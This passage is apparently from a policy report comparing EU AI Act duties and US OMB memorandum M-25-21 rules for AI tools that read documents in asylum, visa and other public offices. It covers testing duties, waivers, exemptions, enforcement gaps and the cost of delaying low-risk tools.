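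These rules may change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### What US agencies must do

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent federal agencies memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

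Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that agencies had 365 days to document these practices, so the deadline passed in April 2026. They must stop using AI that doesn't comply, unless they have a waiver.

The memorandum requires the agency that uses the system to test it, whereas the AI Act puts that duty mainly on the provider. The American approach is closer to what Yuan and colleagues recommended, since an agency can test the system on its own documents.

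However, an agency could point out that people review every case, as the creator of the Veterans Affairs contract tool did, and argue that its AI falls outside the definition because it is not a principal basis for decisions. The agency could argue this even if reviewers have only minutes for each case.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements if compliance would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* (2025). The agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB. Pilots may be exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the same officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable. How much the pilot exemption covers depends on what an agency considers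 limited; the health department's redaction pilot processed tens of thousands of pages in a single test.

M-25-21 replaced a similar memorandum from the Biden administration, and the Federation of American Scientists still treated it as the current guidance in 2026. A later OMB memorandum adds to it by requiring suppliers to give agencies benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, along with acceptable use policies, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The scores and policies roughly match the two safeguards, except that benchmark scores aren't a test in the target domain.

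Agencies must list their AI uses in an annual inventory, which lets the public see that a system exists but not necessarily how accurately it reads documents. M-25-21 would be more useful to the public if it required agencies to publish error rates for critical fields.

### Research, national security and enforcement

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, so Yuan and colleagues have no duty under it to test their decoding method on asylum files before publishing the code. A company that built the method into a product for asylum offices would have a duty to test it. This division is sensible because researchers can't foresee every use, but it means a warning in a paper has no legal force until someone turns the method into a product.

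The EU's AI Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the US, M-25-21 excludes national security systems, as Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* notes. The chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo would probably fall under the US exemption. Intelligence services have some of the largest collections of private documents, so the general rules don't apply where better document reading may expose the most people.

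Enforcement is weak even where the rules apply. Under the AI Act, most providers of Annex III systems certify their own compliance. The European Union notes that only biometric systems on that list can need assessment by an outside body. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities, which run the asylum offices and the courts. In the US, the official who can waive the rules for a system works for the agency that wants to use it.

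### The cost of delaying a harmless tool

Strict duties can also keep useful tools out of offices that need them. If a visa office receives 100,000 applications a year and a sorting tool would save three minutes on each, the tool would save 5,000 hours of work a year. If legal preparation delays it by six months, the office loses 2,500 hours and applicants wait longer. The harm from a misfiled letter is usually small, as long as officials can still see the whole file. EU legislators accepted part of this argument when they postponed the duties, because compliance had proved more burdensome than they expected.

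The exemption for narrow procedural tasks should spare the sorting tool's provider most of the cost. The provider may still face uncertainty, because it has to classify its own system and an authority may later disagree. A cautious provider might remove a harmless feature, such as flagging the most recent medical letter, to avoid suggesting that the tool ranks evidence.

The argument is weaker against a modest duty to measure errors. A tool that summarises medical reports can do far more damage than one that sorts documents, yet both can claim the same exemption. Requiring providers of exempt tools to publish an error rate for critical fields would distinguish between them without imposing the full high-risk regime. Most of the cost would come from labelling the test pages, and a provider could spread it over all its customers.
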